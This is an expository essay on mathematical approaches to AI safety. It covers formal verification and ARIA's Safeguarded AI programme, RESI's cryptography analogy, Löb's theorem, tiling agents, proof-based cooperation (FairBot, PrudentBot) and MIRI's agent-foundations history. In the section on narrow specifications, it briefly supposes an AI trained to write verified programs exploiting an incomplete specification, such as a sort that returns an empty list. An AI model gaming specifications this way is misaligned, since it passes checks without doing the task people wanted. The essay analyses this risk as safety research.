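Proofs about software also leave out the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. For example, repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row, which no proof about the program would have covered. They suggest extending the proofs down to the hardware and using sensors and processors that reveal tampering. The proofs would then cover more of the system, but someone would still have to justify their assumptions about whatever remains outside them.

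### Narrow specifications and cheap proofs

These objections don't rule out proving more modest things. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. The last example works only because it is limited to certain pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but writing a specification that excluded every harmful sequence would require predicting what an unfamiliar one does in the body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares a biological specification to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

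Narrow specifications have worked in practice. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the amount of work that proofs required, which grew quickly with the size of the system. A company that insisted on proofs could also lose to a competitor that released its product sooner.

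AI is changing how much work verification takes. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI systems had to write the code along with the proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The rates are probably higher now, given how many Lean proofs AI models wrote in 2026. Tegmark proposes having powerful networks write verified programs and deploying those programs instead of the networks. People would not need to follow the proofs, since a program of about 300 lines of Python can check them.

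The specification matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A human programmer would hardly exploit that omission, but an AI system trained to produce verified programs might. A proof has to cover every case, which is why the people behind the British programme expect proofs to be harder to game than tests. But a proof establishes only the stated property, so a system can still exploit a specification that states the wrong one.

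People can check a specification for sorting by reading it carefully. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so mathematicians can check it however long the proof is. A formal statement of good behaviour for a general assistant could run to thousands of lines, and a subtle mistake in it would be as hard to find as one in a long program. Ammann similarly expects that as proof becomes automatic, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and their assumptions, and wants tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples.

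*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety. If people still build general AI systems because they are more useful than verified programs, those systems will still need to be made safe. Tegmark's proposal therefore depends on how much of what people want from AI can be done by programs with specifications.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction and has backed it with £59 million. The original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

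In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer pay a dedicated team to develop AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the abilities it needed would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that team went to tools for modelling and proof. The programme later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

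The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. As of early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner will attack what they build. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call. Some theoretical work also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on logic for verified machine learning, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, two of the researchers behind Vehicle.

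The new plan is more achievable because it needs much less from the specification and the world model. Its proofs are about firewalls and similar software, and the AI system is the tool that writes them. Better-defended infrastructure would limit the damage from a dangerous AI system but would not make the system itself safer.

### The analogy with cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is more ambitious. Its founders are Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. RESI wants precise definitions of safety, mechanisms that provably meet them, and proofs of what is impossible. Its model is cryptography. Designers used to patch each cipher after someone broke it, until researchers found definitions of security and built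 schemes to satisfy them. RESI has not yet chosen its working groups' topics and leaders, so for now we can only assess the analogy to cryptography.

The standard definition of secure encryption, which goes back to work by Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s, takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

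$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \leq \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ becomes negligible as the key length $n$ grows.

Under this definition, a secure public-key encryption scheme has to use randomness. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so an attacker who has chosen "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk" can encrypt both and compare the results with the encrypted message from the referee. If the scheme always encrypts a given message the same way, the attacker wins every time. The definition changed how people design systems, an effect RESI aims to repeat.

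Several conditions made this possible. The referee only has to compare the guess with the message it picked. The game contains only messages, keys and computations, so it needs no model of biology or human behaviour. It covers all efficient attackers, however clever they are and whatever they want. Cryptographers also design the scheme themselves, so they can choose one that suits the proof.

Harm does not meet the first condition, because the referee in a similar game for harmful advice would have to decide whether the advice harmed the user, which requires the definition we were missing. Trained networks do not meet the last condition, because nobody chose their mechanisms, though people can still design the protocols and permissions around them. The analogy is better for problems with a simple referee, such as checking whether an answer comes with a valid proof or whether a program obtained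 a key it should not have. RESI lists verification and delegation among its possible first directions, and these may well suit the method. A proof that some safety property is unachievable would also be useful, because people would then know not to rely on that property.

Most of cryptography's guarantees depend on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. RESI says that cryptographic inventions have withstood decades of attack. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption. According to *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government stated on December 2 that AI companies' discoveries affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in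 some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

These discoveries leave the definition of security intact, and engineers can use it to judge the replacements. But replacing a broken scheme takes time, and anyone who has stored old messages may be able to read them. If a safety mechanism for superintelligence relied on a similar assumption, its adversary would be unusually good at finding out whether the assumption was false.

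## Self-reference, provability and the logic-based alignment programme

In most of the proposals above, people use tools to prove something about an AI system. Researchers at MIRI studied what happens when an AI system must itself prove things about other systems that reason as it does. An AI that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement would face this problem, because it would have to judge whether the new version is safe to run. MIRI (2024) dates its focus on this research, which it calls agent foundations, to 2013. It became the longest-running attempt to get alignment results from mathematical logic.

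### Löb's theorem

Let $S$ be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so $S$ can express the statement "there is a proof of $P$ in $S$", written $\Box P$. If $S$ is sound, everything it proves is true, so we might expect $S$ to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$. Löb's theorem shows that it can't. With $S \vdash P$ for "$S$ proves $P$", the theorem is

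$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } S \vdash P.$$

So $S$ proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only for statements $P$ that it proves anyway. When $P$ is $0 = 1$, this conditional amounts to the claim that $S$ does not prove $0 = 1$, which means that $S$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if $S$ proved this claim, it would also prove $0 = 1$. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

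The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about its own provability. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Call this sentence $L$, and let $P$ be "Santa Claus exists", so $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. Suppose $S$ proves $\Box P \to P$.

1. A proof of $L$ would give a proof of $P$. Anyone who had a proof of $L$ could check it and so prove $\Box L$, and $L$ and $\Box L$ together yield $P$. $S$ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
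2. Combining this with the assumption $\Box P \to P$, $S$ proves $\Box L \to P$.
3. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $S$ has proved $L$.
4. $S$ can check that proof, so it proves $\Box L$.
5. From steps 2 and 4, $S$ proves $P$.

If the sentence contained "true" instead of "provable", the same reasoning would prove that Santa Claus exists without any assumption. This paradox doesn't arise in a consistent system of this kind, because the system can define provability for its own sentences but not truth.

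### An agent that builds its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called agents "tiling" if they approve building very similar agents with similar goals, as tiles repeat across a floor. They found that Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward way to formalize such agents.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in $S$ that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $S$ but works faster. The agent can't examine every action the successor might take, since it would then have little reason to build one. It needs a general argument about whatever action $b$ the successor chooses:

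$$\text{the successor does } b \;\to\; \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \;\to\; \mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

The agent can easily infer $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, because the successor's code lets it take an action only after proving that action safe. To get from there to $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, the agent needs $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \to \mathrm{Safe}(b)$. If it could prove this implication for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. An agent with a sound system therefore can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though the successor follows the agent's own rule.

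The agent could use a stronger system, with an extra axiom that whatever $S$ proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses $S$, but that successor could not approve another that uses $S$. If the original agent starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system before it proves is true, and each generation gives up one, the tenth generation of successors is left with plain $S$, which would be a strange limit on an agent meant to improve itself.

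Critics objected that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, and that an AI could require a proof of safety with every proposed change. MIRI's defenders answered that the problem starts with this requirement. The obstacle is real, but it arises only when an agent's sole reason to trust its successor is that the successor will have proofs. If "safe" means only that a car stays below a speed limit, the successor could send every command through a small program that caps the speed, and the agent could prove that this program works without assuming anything about the successor's proofs. People who rely on Lean also avoid the obstacle, because they assume that Lean's rules are sound rather than proving it within Lean.

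The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, a score averaged over possible outcomes. The problem of trusting successors therefore remains even without the demand for proof, and these results still concern idealized agents.

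### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by confessing. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

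Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but this is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the original defect against it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what PA can prove about the other's. It seems just as consistent for both to find a proof and cooperate as for both to find none and defect.

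Löb's theorem decides between these outcomes. Let $A$ be "FairBot 1 cooperates" and $B$ be "FairBot 2 cooperates". From the code of the two programs, PA proves

$$\Box A \to B \quad\text{and}\quad \Box B \to A.$$

A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would yield a proof of each half, and each program would then cooperate. So PA proves

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B),$$

and by Löb's theorem it proves $A \wedge B$. Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so it also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

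The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose two programs cooperate by default and defect only if they can prove that the other will defect. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for "defects", the same argument proves that both defect. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof, so a default that seems more trusting leads to the worse result.

As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

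| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot has to look for the extra proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. PrudentBot gets around the limit on self-trust the same way the agent with extra axioms does.

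A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Barasz and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that checks every proof up to a fixed length. A bounded form of Löb's theorem guarantees cooperation if the limit is high enough. That search is infeasible in practice, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives $10^{100}$ strings of length 50. There is a much faster method for programs whose behaviour reduces to a formula about provability, and two of the researchers implemented it to check their results, but a trained network is unlikely to reduce to such a formula.

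### Self-interpreters and logical induction

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein translated Löb's theorem into type theory. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, $\Box X$ becomes the type of source code for programs of type $X$. A function of type $\Box X \to X$ is an interpreter, because it takes such code and returns the value the code computes. If a language had an interpreter for its own programs at every type, it would have one at the empty type, which corresponds to "false". Löb's theorem would turn that interpreter into a program of the empty type, making the language inconsistent. So if Löb's theorem holds in a language where every program halts, that language can't have a full interpreter for itself. Python can have one because Python programs may run forever.

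The paper formalizes the theorem in Agda in several ways. The shortest takes 12 lines, but it adds Löb's theorem to a tiny language as a basic rule and shows that the rule is consistent. A version of about 100 lines assumes that the language has types that refer to their own code and derives the theorem from that. The paper also writes FairBot as a typed program. Jason Gross was later first author of *Compact Proofs*, but that paper's proofs about trained transformers don't use Löb's theorem.

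Agents that act only on proof also cannot use a good guess about a mathematical question. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, including digits of $\pi$ that nobody has calculated. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. Their criterion is that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. Suppose a reasoner priced "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 50 cents for every large $n$. A trader who sold one share in each statement would make about 40 cents a share on average, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion,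 and proved that it learns to trust its own future beliefs without running into the usual paradoxes. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and the guarantees may hold only after an extremely long time.

### Four arguments for the programme

It is not obvious how such theorems would make an AI system safer. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that researchers disagreed about this, and distinguished four arguments that people had conflated.

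| Argument | What the research is supposed to provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, such as how a flawed decision procedure could fail | It may speed up AI capabilities as well |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agency, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory is too far removed from real systems |
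| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same objections, against a much stronger claim |

Rice and Manheim use quantifiers to explain the difference between the last two arguments. Let $U(x)$ mean that we understand the AI system $x$ well enough to predict its behaviour. Precise specification requires a theory that makes $U(x)$ true for some advanced system, which we could then build. Prediction requires a theory that makes $U(x)$ true for every advanced system, including those that other people have trained by methods nobody understands.

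Only the prediction argument therefore implies that the work should yield direct results about trained networks, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made it. They name Wentworth, who criticised readable-looking causal diagrams, as someone who does pursue that goal. Most supporters of MIRI's theorems never said the theorems would explain language models, so it would be unfair to judge the theorems a failure on that basis.

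Precise specification helps only if someone builds advanced AI from the theory, and developers have instead built their most capable systems by training neural networks. Deconfusion could help with any kind of system, because it aims at clearer thinking. Its supporters compare working on alignment without it to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus, but the comparison holds only if there is a comparable theory to find. Deconfusion is also hard to test, because researchers can become less confused without anyone building a safer system.

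### Why logic?

The choice of logic was controversial from early on. In an online debate in 2013, a sceptic asked why logic would be a better starting point than game theory, physics or neural networks, when people reason perfectly well without mathematical logic. A supporter answered that an AI has to reason, that logic is the formal study of reasoning, and that if we don't understand reasoning we won't know what we are building. The sceptic replied that we can make a window shade and know it will block light without knowing how it does so.

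Developers have since built systems that can reason their way to new mathematical proofs, and they did so without a formal theory of reasoning, so the sceptic was right that such a theory wasn't necessary. But nobody can predict a language model's behaviour as confidently as a window shade's. That justifies the supporter's worry about not knowing what we are building, though the worry alone doesn't show that logic is the remedy.

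In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a funder of MIRI, estimated that this research had about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. Dewey thought a mature version had roughly a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research, and a 10% chance after accounting for other research. These were one person's judgements, though Dewey could draw on reviews by eight outside academics, who mostly saw little potential for the work to reduce risks from AI.

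Dewey's main reason was the lack of precedents. Rice and Manheim quote Dewey's examples, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which are mathematical descriptions of an ideal agent and an ideal predictor. Both descriptions closely resemble MIRI's work, but Dewey knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Since the most capable systems are still trained networks, Dewey's reasoning now supports a lower number.

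### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI had already begun to shift its focus, and from 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new set of research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, and Soares's verdict did not cover that work.

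In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of frontier AI. That June, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave to continue its work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team.

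The pessimism of Soares and Yudkowsky carries some weight because they had sponsored the research. But they were mainly pessimistic about time, and did not say that the theorems were wrong or that the problems were the wrong ones. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, speaking personally, that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A commenter on the January 2024 announcement argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

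Manheim has since defended mathematical safety research against the objection that it is too late. Manheim argues that forecasts of AI progress are uncertain, and that methods that work on human-level systems may fail on much more capable ones, so foundational work could matter even if today's methods succeed. Manheim also notes that machine learning safety research often investigates problems that foundational work identified years earlier. This is a good case for incidental utility, but it doesn't show that the field's theorems help solve those problems. Manheim doesn't expect the research to make AI safe within a few years, so the disagreement with MIRI's leaders is largely about how much time there is and whether policy can extend it.

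### What the theorems imply for trained models

The theorems of Barasz, Garrabrant and their colleagues concern programs that search for proofs or set prices by a stated rule. Neither paper applies its results to a trained network, which would be hard because a trained network doesn't meet the assumptions. Similarly, the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to trusting a successor doesn't stop a language model from helping to build its replacement, because the model does so without requiring a proof in a fixed formal system. Someone still has to decide whether the replacement is safe, probably by relying on tests.

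Games in which players read each other's code are a more promising application, since language models can read and write programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which studies such games, uses Löb's theorem in an appendix to show that FairBot cooperates with itself. The result holds no matter who wrote FairBot, so it would apply to a FairBot program that a language model submitted to a tournament, just as Lean's soundness applies to a proof that Claude wrote.

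The theorem would not apply if the model read its opponent's code and chose a move itself. It requires that a player cooperate whenever there is a proof that its opponent will, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The model might misread the code, or understand it and defect anyway. If two models cooperated in an experiment, that would not show that Löb's theorem explained it, because they might have been responding to a friendly comment in the code, or training might have made them cooperative in general. An experimenter could start to tell these explanations apart by removing the comments and scrambling the names.

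FairBot's protection against exploitation extends to trained opponents. Suppose a network reads FairBot's code and outputs a move, with any random choices fixed in advance. The network's run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove which move it makes. FairBot then makes the same move, and nobody has to understand the network. But this doesn't require Löb's theorem or even a search for proofs, because FairBot could run the network and copy its move.

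Löb's theorem becomes useful when both players try to predict each other, since two programs that ran each other would never finish. A simpler solution is for a program to cooperate without checking 5% of the time, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of runs ends after about 20 on average, when one cooperates without checking, and every earlier program in the chain copies that move. However, a program that always defects can exploit this strategy 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that simulate their opponents, and mentions programs based on Löb's theorem as another way to make cooperation robust. Simulation is probably easier to use with trained models, because it only requires running them.
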